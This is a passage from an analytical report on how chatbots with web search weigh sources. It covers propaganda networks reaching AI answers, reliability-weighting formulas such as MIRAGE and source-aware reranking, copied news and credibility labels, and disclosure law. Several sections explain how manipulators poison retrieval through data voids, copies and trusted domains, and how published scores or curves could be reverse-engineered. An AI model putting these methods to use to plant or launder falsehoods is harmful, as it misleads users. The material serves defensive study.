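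Counting only Pravda sites also understates how much Russian state material reaches chatbots. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers. But 18% of the answers cited at least one source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded sources for a pro-Russian position.

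Such material can also reach chatbots through other websites. ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, so a block list with only RT's own domain would have missed it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, which means the sites' claims can reach AI models through a more respectable source. The problem has continued. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July that chatbots including Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

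### Which signals resist which attack

No study has tested all these attacks against all the signals, but how each signal works gives a fairly clear idea of which attacks it would help against.

| Attack | Signals it can exploit | Signals that should resist it better |
|---|---|---|
| Content farms | Fit with the query and numbers of links | Distance from known good sites, and raters' checks for effort |
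| Bought domains and rented space | Old links and scores for whole sites | Ratings of individual pages |
| Posts on open platforms | Models' preferences for familiar sites | Ratings of individual pages, and links to the post itself |
| Lookalike newspapers | Models' preference for newspapers | Links from established sites, and domain ratings that check ownership |
| Fake shops | Similarity to a known brand | Links from the real brand and established sites |
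| Data voids | Any signal that only compares the available pages | A minimum standard that applies even without competition |

Signals that are harder to manipulate often work slowly. *The Alaska Independent* registered its website on 30 May 2026, less than six months before the election, and a rating organisation needs time to find a new site and investigate its owners. Rating pages individually prevents a page from benefiting from its site's reputation, but people can check only a tiny share of the web.

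A minimum standard for sources in data voids would keep out some pages about invented supplements, but it could also exclude a Faroese newspaper that is the only source on a local dispute. A chatbot could instead report what a page claims and say that it found no other source. This would keep the newspaper's story available and still warn users about the supplement.

### Whether AI answers are easier to mislead than search results

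A list of search results gives readers clues that an AI answer can hide. Someone who sees only unfamiliar blogs and forum posts has reason to be suspicious, but a chatbot can turn one such page into a confident paragraph. However, a chatbot can also read several pages and correct a false premise in the question.

Chatbots did better than search engines in the most direct comparison of the two. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the story were true. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and compared the answers with the first page of results from four search engines.

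On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the search engines to leave a false story completely unchallenged. The scoring was somewhat lenient to both. A search engine passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, although a user might never open that link. A chatbot avoided complete failure if it included a caveat anywhere. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

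The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures provided useful context. Summaries and chatbots both use language models, so the difference suggests that an AI answer's resistance to manipulation depends a lot on how the company builds the product.

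NPR asked only about stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, so its results do not show how chatbots compare with search engines on subjects that nobody has checked. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Guerra and colleagues did not test search engines on their planted topics, but the chatbots did not warn users in nearly three-quarters of the affected answers, which is a serious weakness. Chatbots are probably harder to manipulate than search results when good pages exist, but easier when the manipulator's page is the only one available.

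## Weighting evidence by source reliability

Developers who build their own retrieval systems can decide how much a source's reputation counts. They usually do this with a reliability weight, a number that raises or lowers a document's score according to its source. They can set the weights by hand or have a program estimate them from how often sources agree.

### Multiplying similarity by a weight

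Many retrieval systems rank documents only by how closely their meaning matches the query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple change that multiplies this similarity by a weight for the type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) is the similarity between the query q and the document d, and λ(s) is the weight for the document's source type. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgment about health information.

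| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose a health agency's page has a similarity of 0.70 to the question about drinking water with meals, and a blog post that echoes the question's wording has 0.85. The blog post ranks first on similarity alone. If similarity is multiplied by a reliability weight of 0.90 for the agency and 0.50 for the blog, the agency's page scores 0.63 and the blog post about 0.43. Even a perfect match would give the blog post only 0.50. But the weighting also helps a manipulator who can get a false page onto a trusted site, such as a government website. With a similarity of 0.85 and the same 0.90 weight, that page would score about 0.77 and outrank both.

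Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the rule with ten queries on 120 health documents. Ten of the documents were deliberately misleading, and all ten were labeled AI-generated or user-generated. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. However, a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was inaccurate. The weights contain no information about topics, so the improvement may only reflect which types of source happened to cover the topics in this small collection.

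The share of misleading documents in the top five is a better test of the weights. It fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten queries. An AI-generated page needs more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it, so the misleading pages that stayed in the top five were probably on subjects that few reputable documents covered. The test was also easy, because every misleading document was labeled accurately. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rule could avoid the penalty by giving false content a reputable label.

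### Letting agreement outweigh reputation

A designer can instead give reputation a minor role and rely mainly on agreement between pages. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a system that treats each sentence on the retrieved pages as a claim. A second model estimates whether claims from different pages support or contradict one another. Each claim c then gets a score:

s(c) = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 · trust + 0.3 · r

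Here, n is the number of other claims that support c, and r measures how well the page matched the query, with 1 for the best match. The trust value depends on the website's address: 0.90 for Wikipedia and similar reference sites, 0.80 for government and university addresses, 0.65 for .org addresses, 0.50 for .com addresses, and 0.20 for forums.

With these values, two forums can outvote an encyclopedia. If the forums agree with each other, each claim has one supporter.

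| Evidence | Agreement | Trust | Score before adding 0.3 · r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encyclopedia page, no support | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two forum pages that agree | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.79 each |
| Two encyclopedia pages that agree | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.14 each |
| Three forum pages that agree | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 each |

A perfect match would raise the single encyclopedia page only to 0.75, so the two forums outweigh it however well the pages fit the query. Three forums would also narrowly outweigh two encyclopedias if all the pages fit equally well.

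The next step can remove the encyclopedia's claim altogether. MIRAGE looks for the set of claims with the highest total score, which rises by up to one point for each supporting link between claims and falls by up to one point for each contradiction. If the encyclopedia clearly contradicts both forums, keeping its claim subtracts nearly two points and adds at most 0.75. The two forum claims then pass the final check, which requires at least two different domains and rejects a set only if nearly all its links are contradictions. The model would receive them under the heading "Verified claims". MIRAGE also searches for rebuttals of the leading claims, and any it finds might weaken the forum claims.

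Eletter and colleagues deliberately gave agreement this much weight so that one prestigious page could not override many others. The approach works well when false pages contradict one another. In their tests, a language model inserted factual errors into passages one at a time, so the errors were unlikely to match. With errors in half the passages, GPT-4o-mini's factuality score was 53.9% with ordinary retrieval and 83.4% with MIRAGE. With errors in every passage, MIRAGE raised the score from 39.9% to 78.0%, mainly by rejecting the passages and having the model answer from memory. The researchers acknowledge that falsehoods repeated across several sources may look trustworthy.

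The trust values are also crude. In a worked example about Alan Turing, Eletter and colleagues manually gave three invented, unreliable websites a trust value of 0.20. Their rules would give one of these sites, biographyfacts.org, 0.65 for its .org address, while Britannica gets 0.50 for its .com address.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Agreement can also be used to estimate the weights themselves. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation labels suit little-known sources badly and may not reflect accuracy. Their method puts the same set of questions to every source, with a language model reading off each source's answers. At first all sources have equal weight. The program finds the answer with the most weighted votes for each question, then calculates each source's estimated reliability,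 w:

w = answers that match the winning answer / answers given

It turns this value, w, into a weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the process until the weights settle.

In one example, the method queried six sources about when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. The two sources that agreed had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and a combined weight of about 1.5. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of about 4.3, so the method correctly chose 2017, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen 2018.

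The method beat a simple majority vote even when most sources were unreliable. With nine sources, seven of which were right only 10% of the time, it answered 55.8% of questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for the majority vote. Knowing each source's exact reliability would not have improved the result. But the bad sources chose independently among nine wrong answers, which scattered their votes, while the good sources tended to agree on the truth.

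Copying removes this advantage. Suppose a system has seven sources that all answer every question. Three are independent and right 80% of the time, and the other four copy a website outside the system that is right 40% of the time. The four copies win every vote, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 6. If wrong answers never coincide, an independent source matches the copies only when both are right, which happens 32% of the time, so its weight is about 1.2. In the next round, the copies have a combined weight of 24 and the independent sources have less than 4, so repeating the process cannot correct the error.

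A source can also earn credit when it is the only one to answer a question, because its answer becomes the accepted one by default and counts as a match. This would help a small newspaper with an exclusive story, but also a manipulator who fills a data void.

Hwang and colleagues tried the method on claims by two politicians and posts from a breaking-news account, using Google News for comparison. It estimated their reliabilities at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 found by checking the claims against fact-checkers' verdicts. The researchers warn that specialised subjects are harder because they have fewer sources to compare. *CrEst* (2025) takes a related approach, estimating each document's credibility from its distance to the other retrieved documents. Copies lie close together, so they might distort this kind of estimate too.

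### When another source adds evidence

A source that copies another should not count as extra evidence. In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how novices can choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that additional believers strengthen a claim only if they are at least partly independent of those already counted. If a guru's followers accept whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing, because they would have agreed whether or not it was true.

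Suppose a source reports a claim 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, so a claim that began with a 50% chance of being true now has an 80% chance.

| What the second source does | Effect on the odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates independently, with the same accuracy | Multiplies them by 4 | 94% |
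| Reprints everything | No change | 80% |
| Reprints every true claim but rejects half the false ones | Multiplies them by 2 | 89% |

The last row shows why Goldman requires only partial independence. An editor who checks agency reports before reprinting them adds some evidence, even without doing any original reporting.

By the same arithmetic, MIRAGE seems to give too much weight to small groups of less reliable sources. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. It would take six independent 60% sources to outweigh one 90% source, but in MIRAGE two forums can outweigh an encyclopedia. The comparison is rough because MIRAGE's trust values are not measured accuracy rates.

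Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the genuine copies they classified came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out many articles that could have matched.

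They also showed four models false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
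| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Of the four models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably used information about where the reports came from. But it accepted every claim when the reports were worded differently, and a manipulator can easily reword reports with a language model. None of the four is among the latest models, so newer ones may do better.

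A system can protect weaker models from copied falsehoods by showing them only one report from each group of copies. Schuster and colleagues suggested the same remedy for repeated tables. Metales and colleagues tested it on real news articles into which they had inserted false claims. Removing the copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied falsehoods from roughly 60% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

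Copied articles are hard to detect. A detector based on shared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. Comparing the names of people, places and organisations caught most machine rewrites, but only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that neither method solves the problem of outlets that coordinate a falsehood without copying one another.

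A more direct approach is to trace each page's evidence to its origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades search agents. The grader identifies where each cited source's support for the main claim originated and checks for at least two separate origins. Under this rule, the three medical websites with Mayo Clinic's text on water would count as one origin.

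### Training models to use credibility labels

A designer can show the weights to the model as labels instead of using them to reorder pages. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that the models of the time made limited use of such labels, so they trained models to follow them. They labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility and had GPT-3.5 explain the correct answers, taking the labels into account. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the questions, labelled documents and explanations.

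The labels in the training data reflected only how well each document matched the question, but the models learned to use labels about source reliability too. In one test, they answered multiple-choice news questions using a set of articles that was three-quarters fake. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no training on labels, answered 20% correctly without them and 32% with them. The fake articles made its score without labels worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A Mistral model trained to use labels answered 61% correctly.

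Every fake article in that test had a low label, which a real system could not guarantee. Label quality made a large difference on another set of questions, which required combining several documents. One trained model scored 34% on them with automatic relevance labels and 63% with perfect ones.

Pan and colleagues argue that labelling a doubtful page is better than deleting it, because the label may be wrong. Their results for ChatGPT mostly support this. On six of seven datasets, ChatGPT did better when it was given all the documents with their labels. On the seventh, which contained questions about current events, it did better when the low-rated documents were deleted. Deletion may suit outdated pages, which are easier to identify than unreliable ones.

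Later work, such as *CrEst*, has looked for ways to produce labels without human annotators. Some newer models may also need less training to use the labels. But the models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed widely in their use of a source's record, so a developer has to check whether a particular model acts on the labels it receives.

### Curated collections

A curated collection is the extreme case of weighting, in which documents an editor has approved get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared such a collection with open web search for a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume Iceland's membership talks.

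The collection had about 670 expert-written articles from 2011 to 2013. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the collection and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| Reviewers' assessment | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
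| Had relevant sources, when it answered the question | 78% | 65% |
| Was factually accurate, when it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Was publishable with minor edits, when it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The flag rates are not directly comparable because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but could flag articles in the collection only as outdated, since editors had already approved them. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the model answered well when the collection covered the subject, and otherwise usually responded that it lacked the information.

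Weaker controls did not solve the problem on the open web, where the prompt already told the model to prefer reputable sources and listed trusted domains. In a separate experiment, adding the list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. The model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. Reviewers might not have noticed weak sources from the writing alone, because answers with flagged sources addressed the question and avoided hallucinations about as often as the others.

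A service could search its collection first and use the web only when the collection has no answer, but it would need the web often. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed with both sources, the web answered 82 that the collection did not, and the collection answered eight that the web did not. Some of that gap comes from the collection's age, so the collection would probably have done better in Einarsson and colleagues' study if editors had kept it up to date.

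### The cost to a correct but obscure source

Weighting sources by reliability helps most when several reputable, independent sources cover a question, because dropping an obscure page from the results then removes little unique information. It also depends on reliability labels that are hard to fake and that track accuracy on the subject, as reputation seemed to do in AuthorityBench's filtering test.

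Weighting by reliability does the most harm when an obscure source is the only one with the answer, like the Faroese newspaper with its fishing dispute. If the retrieval system does not recognise the newspaper, it counts as an unknown source under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights and scores at most 0.35. Any government page with a similarity above 0.39 would outrank it, even a general page about fishing licences. Weights for whole types of source have a similar effect on unusual members of a type, since a kidney specialist's blog gets the same 0.50 as a hobbyist's.

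Feedback may never raise a weight that starts too low, because the source's pages may not rank high enough to be judged. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested a version that adjusted the weights after each query according to which results were useful. After ten queries, the weights for government pages and research had risen, but those for blogs and unknown sources had not changed, because no pages of those types had reached the top five.

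Making the weights more equal would give obscure sources a better chance, but it would also weaken the protection against unreliable ones. A designer could instead reserve one place in the results for the page that best matches the query, whatever its source, and pass it to the model labeled as low credibility. A manipulator's page could also take that place, so the designer would first have to confirm that the model acts on the label.

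## Whether the signals should be open to inspection

A signal is open to inspection if users or outsiders can see and check it, whether or not they can change it. Without inspection, a Faroese newspaper could disappear from a chatbot's answers because a developer gave unknown sources a low weight, and its editors would never find out. Google keeps its most important quality score secret, while NewsGuard and Wikipedia publish similar judgements.

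### Four things a company could show

Calls for transparency about sources can refer to any of four disclosures. A company could publish its rules for rating sources, such as Google's rater handbook or NewsGuard's nine criteria. It could publish the score it gives a particular source. It could explain why an answer used a particular source, for example because the page ranked first after weighting. Or it could list the pages that the search returned but the answer did not use.

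| Disclosure | What it would show in the water example | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Health pages should agree with expert consensus | Rated sites and the public |
| Score | The quality score of the newspaper that carries Sabherwal's column | Rated sites, auditors and rivals |
| Reason | Mayo Clinic's page ranked first and the column twelfth | The user, and the newspaper |
| Unused pages | The search found the column, but the answer did not cite it | The user and auditors |

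Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences do not always match their behaviour, so a company cannot supply the third disclosure just by asking the model why it chose a source. A log of each page's rank, weight and any filter that removed it would be more trustworthy, although it would not show what the model did with the text.

### Contesting a judgement

The main argument for disclosure is that people cannot contest a judgement they cannot see. VERA Files changed its ratings of the TikTok video about water because a reader could see them and ask for a review. A publisher that loses visitors from Google cannot do the same, because it cannot tell whether its quality score fell, a competitor improved or people stopped searching for its subject. An error in a site-wide score also affects every page on the site, and could affect every chatbot that uses the same search supplier.

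Disclosing ratings can expose the rater to legal and financial pressure. Outlets have sued NewsGuard over scores they could read, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation cost it a large part of its revenue. An outlet that suspects Google of marking it down has no score to cite in a complaint. Secrecy therefore protects honest and careless raters equally from pressure.

### What secrecy protects

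Google relies on inspecting its own signals to find mistakes. Hyung-Jin Kim said in the interview filed by the U.S. Department of Justice that engineers make almost all of Google's ranking signals by hand, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. He considered this a big advantage over Microsoft, whose complex machine learning systems are harder to repair. Google has also tried to split the output of one ranking system based on a language model into parts that its staff can understand.

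Yet Kim did not want competitors to work out the site quality score, Q*. He said it had taken a great deal of work but would be easy to reverse engineer, because it is largely static and depends mostly on the site. The interview notes do not mention spammers as a reason for keeping the score secret, although preventing spam is the usual public argument for secrecy.

Kim also distinguished between descriptions and data. Leaked Google documents had named parts of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds. The documents alone were not enough to copy it, he said, but the data probably would be. The S-shaped curve that Google's engineers often use shows why. It can be rearranged as:

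ln(s/(1 − s)) = k(x − t)

As before, x is the measured feature, s the signal, t the midpoint and k the steepness. Suppose an outsider knows that a page with an originality of 30 gets a signal of 0.12, and one with 70 gets 0.88. The left side of the equation is then about −2 for the first page and 2 for the second. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 4 = 40k, so k is 0.1 and t is 50, and the outsider can work out the whole curve from two scores. Q* combines several inputs, so copying it would take scores from many more sites, but a public score for every site would provide them.

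A spammer could use the same curve to decide where to spend money. Raising originality from 45 to 55 would add 0.24 to the signal, while raising it from 80 to 90 would add only 0.03. If the spammer can raise the measure only by commissioning original articles, readers benefit too. The danger comes from measures that are easy to fake, such as whether an article names its author, since a spammer can invent a name.

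A published score is also harder to game if it updates slowly. A spammer looking for a threshold on a scale of 100 steps can find it in seven tries, by testing the midpoint and halving the range each time. That might take an afternoon if the score updates at once, but 21 months if it updates every three months. Broad grades would slow the search further, because most changes to a site would not change its grade.

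Rounding scores and updating them slowly is not a complete defence, however. Google rarely updated the rounded PageRank in its toolbar, but people still used it to buy and sell links. Danny Sullivan complained about this trade in *RIP Google PageRank score*, a 2016 article for Search Engine Land. Buyers could see which sites already had good scores, so they did not need to know how to improve one.

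| Disclosure | What a manipulator gains | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A list of features to imitate | Little |
| Exact curves and thresholds | The cheapest way to raise a score | Much of the method |
| Scores of sites | A guide to which domains to buy or rent | A ready-made table of scores to copy |
| Reason for one answer | Little from one answer, more from thousands of automated questions | The same |
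| Unused pages | Whether a planted page failed in the search or with the model | A sample of the search results |

Google still uses its rater handbook years after the leaks, which suggests that a company can publish a general rule without making it useless. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact curves and for scores that update immediately. The case for hiding which pages a search found is weak, because a manipulator can already ask a chatbot the same question and see whether the planted page appears.

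The argument also does not apply to an auditor who promises confidentiality. An auditor could compare Q* with the accuracy of a sample of sites, look for errors that mainly affect sites in less widely spoken languages or on one political side, and publish the findings without revealing the scores. The audit would not help a publisher correct its own score unless the company also had to answer individual complaints.

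### Wikipedia's public list

Wikipedia's volunteer editors publish their judgements of sources along with the rules and reasons behind them. Their page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* covers several hundred sources that editors have repeatedly argued about. Its ratings include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last meaning that editors should normally not cite the source at all. Each entry summarises the reasons for the rating and links to the discussions behind it, so readers can check how many there were and how old they are.

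The list avoids two problems with giving each domain a single score. An outlet can have different ratings for different subjects, as Fox News does for politics and for general news. And under the page's guidance, readers should draw no conclusion from a source's absence, which may only mean that nobody has disputed the source. The Faroese newspaper would have no rating, which is fairer than a low one. Media Bias/Fact Check, which several audits of chatbots rely on, is listed as generally unreliable because it is self-published and editors have questioned its method.

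Openness has not prevented disputes over Wikipedia's ratings. In 2017 editors decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable, citing poor fact-checking and fabrication. The newspaper objected that only a few dozen people had taken part. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to intervene, but the foundation leaves such decisions to the editors.

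Both critics could read the arguments and say which ones they thought were wrong, which a publisher cannot do with Q*. But a public discussion can be unrepresentative, because the few people willing to argue about a newspaper for weeks may have strong views about it. The editor who closes a discussion should weigh the arguments rather than count votes. This makes it harder for an organised group to win by numbers, but it gives the editor considerable power.

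Wikipedia's source list seems fairly resistant to the trial and error that would undermine Q* if it were published. A newspaper cannot adjust a page and watch its rating rise, because someone must first persuade editors to reopen the case. The list is weaker on new domains. It covers familiar sources and changes slowly, so it gives little warning about a site that appeared last month. DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had cited sites from the Pravda network.

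### Labels inside chatbot answers

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The announcement mentions no involvement by OpenAI or Google. Users can also open a longer explanation of each score, called a "Nutrition Label". In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, and the extension shows TASS's score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to proceed with "maximum caution".

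The labels show an outside organisation's score for a source, not the score the chatbot's search used. They also leave out pages the model read but did not cite. If an answer drew on Sabherwal's column but linked only to Mayo Clinic, the extension would not label the column. If the answer did cite the column, the label would give the newspaper's score, which reflects its news reporting. A subscriber could mistake that score for a judgement on Sabherwal's claim about digestion.

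NewsGuard gave no evidence that the labels change what people believe, and the best test of its earlier labels found little effect. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly encouraged some participants to install NewsGuard's extension, which marked sources in search results and social media feeds. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in visits to low-quality news sites. The labels also did not make people better at judging popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

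The people who had read the most misinformation seemed to move towards better sources, although the researchers called this evidence only suggestive. Most participants seldom visited unreliable sites, so the warnings had few chances to change what they did. A chatbot that often cites disinformation sites, as GPT-5 did in Vykopal and colleagues' audit, would show warnings to many people who would never have chosen such a site themselves.

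Making a publisher's name more visible seems to do even less. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (2020), Dias, Pennycook and Rand tested nearly 7,000 Americans and found that it made little difference to how well they judged headlines, largely because headlines from distrusted publishers already seemed implausible. A label can help when the content doesn't already seem implausible. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Nassetta and Gross found that labeling the Russian broadcaster RT as state media reduced the effect of a misleading video about elections, but only when the label was too prominent to miss.

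These experiments concerned feeds, headlines and videos. A label might do more good in a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot rewrites what it reads in its own fluent style, which removes many of the clues that made the headlines implausible. But Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links and citations made people trust AI answers more even when the citations were wrong or invented. A high score beside a link could add to that false confidence, because the score does not show whether the answer reports the page accurately. Seo and colleagues found that answers often report pages inaccurately.

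### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Two European laws require companies to explain how they rank information, but only in general terms. Article 5 of the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, known as P2B, requires search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of each. The regulation is mainly meant to protect businesses that reach customers through search engines. Companies do not have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This is much the same distinction as the one above between a general rule and exact curves.

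Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain to users the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and distributes it to the public. This definition covers social networks and marketplaces, but it does not clearly fit general search engines, and it fits chatbots that write private answers even less well.

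P2B fits chatbots better. Its definition of a search engine covers services that search, in principle, all websites on any subject and return results "in any format". A chatbot arguably meets this definition when it searches the web, but not when it answers from its training. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act borrows the same definition, and argues that legislators need to adapt that Act to AI in any case.

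The European Commission proposed repealing P2B in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* states as background that the DSA has made some of P2B redundant. But Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands argued in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that the newer laws do not contain the same obligations as P2B. Some of the four governments had received a notable number of complaints about ranking, which national authorities could no longer handle under P2B if Article 5 were repealed.

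The Commission's proposal would keep a few P2B provisions until the end of 2032, including the definition of a search engine, but would drop Article 5, which requires search engines to explain their ranking. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidance for further work* (2026), member states had largely converged on the P2B provisions by June, and EU leaders wanted agreement on the whole package by the end of the year. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the Council has since produced a fifth compromise text.

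The DSA goes further for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates such a service as a very large platform or search engine, the service must assess the risks it poses to society, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. These duties matter more than Article 27 for a chatbot's source signals, because an auditor can examine scores that would be risky to publish.

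### What Google has to share with its rivals

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) against Google opens some of the company's signals to competitors to restore competition. It requires Google to give qualified competitors a record of every page in its web index.

| Google must share | Google may withhold |
|---|---|
| The page's address and known duplicates | Quality measures, including authoritativeness |
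| When Google first saw and last crawled the page | Popularity measures |
| Its spam score | Algorithms and ranking signals |
| Whether the page suits phones or computers | |
| Data about users behind RankEmbed and Glue, a model of how people respond to results | |

The spam score will help a rival avoid worthless pages but not identify trustworthy ones, since a sincere but mistaken column about digestion, for example, is not spam. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order disclosure of the quality score because most of it did not come from the user data that Google's illegal contracts had helped it collect. The judge compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, and thought it excessive to require its disclosure merely because one stone at the base came from user data.

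The court was less strict about the spam score, although it acknowledged that the evidence also did not establish how far that score used data about users. It justified sharing the score on the grounds that this would help rivals and reveal little proprietary information, and noted that Google had once shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan. The judge did not rule on Google's claim that rivals could use the quality and popularity signals to reverse engineer its ranking, so the judgment sets no precedent on that argument for secrecy.

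Rivals may be able to estimate the quality score anyway. Kim said that competitors who saw Google's logs would have "a notion of 'authority' for a given site", and the court ordered Google to share some of that user data. Privacy protections could remove much of the detail, and Kim made the claim while Google was opposing the order. If he was right, OpenAI or Microsoft could learn roughly which sites Google's systems rate highly, but the sites' owners could not.

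The licence terms keep the data from everyone else. Competitors must renew their certification each year, and they may not sell or share the data without permission from the court or its five-expert technical committee. In its December opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia named OpenAI among the companies that should easily qualify. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has warned that the court cut back the plaintiffs' proposals so far that sharing the data may be ineffective.

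Google must also sell its ranked search results to qualified competitors for five years. A competitor can use them for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year, and for a declining share after that. The judgment covers only queries from human users, not "synthetic" ones, which could rule out searches that a chatbot writes for itself. Google's usual contracts can require a "Powered by Google" notice, but the court would not let Google impose display conditions stricter than the most lenient ones it already offers. A chatbot could therefore rely on Google's ranking without telling its users.

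Both sides have appealed. The government's cross-appeal asks for a ban on Google's payments to companies that distribute its search engine, according to MLex (2026), so a government victory on that point would not open the quality score. In May 2026 the trial judge refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet identify concrete harm. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December.

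Google is fighting a similar order in Europe, where the Commission has told it to share search data under the Digital Markets Act. It appealed in September 2026, arguing that the order would expose people's private searches without sufficient anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). That objection would not apply to a website's quality score, which contains nobody's search history.

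## Whether users should control the signals

A signal is user-controllable if the person asking the question can change it. Users may be able to see a signal without controlling it, or control it without seeing it. NewsGuard's browser extension shows a reader a source's score without changing what the chatbot reads, while Google lets people favour a website without telling them how it scored that site.

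Much of the control belongs to someone other than the user. For example, a hospital that runs a chatbot for its patients can restrict which sites the model searches, but the patients usually can't.

| Form of control | What it changes | Effect on the water question |
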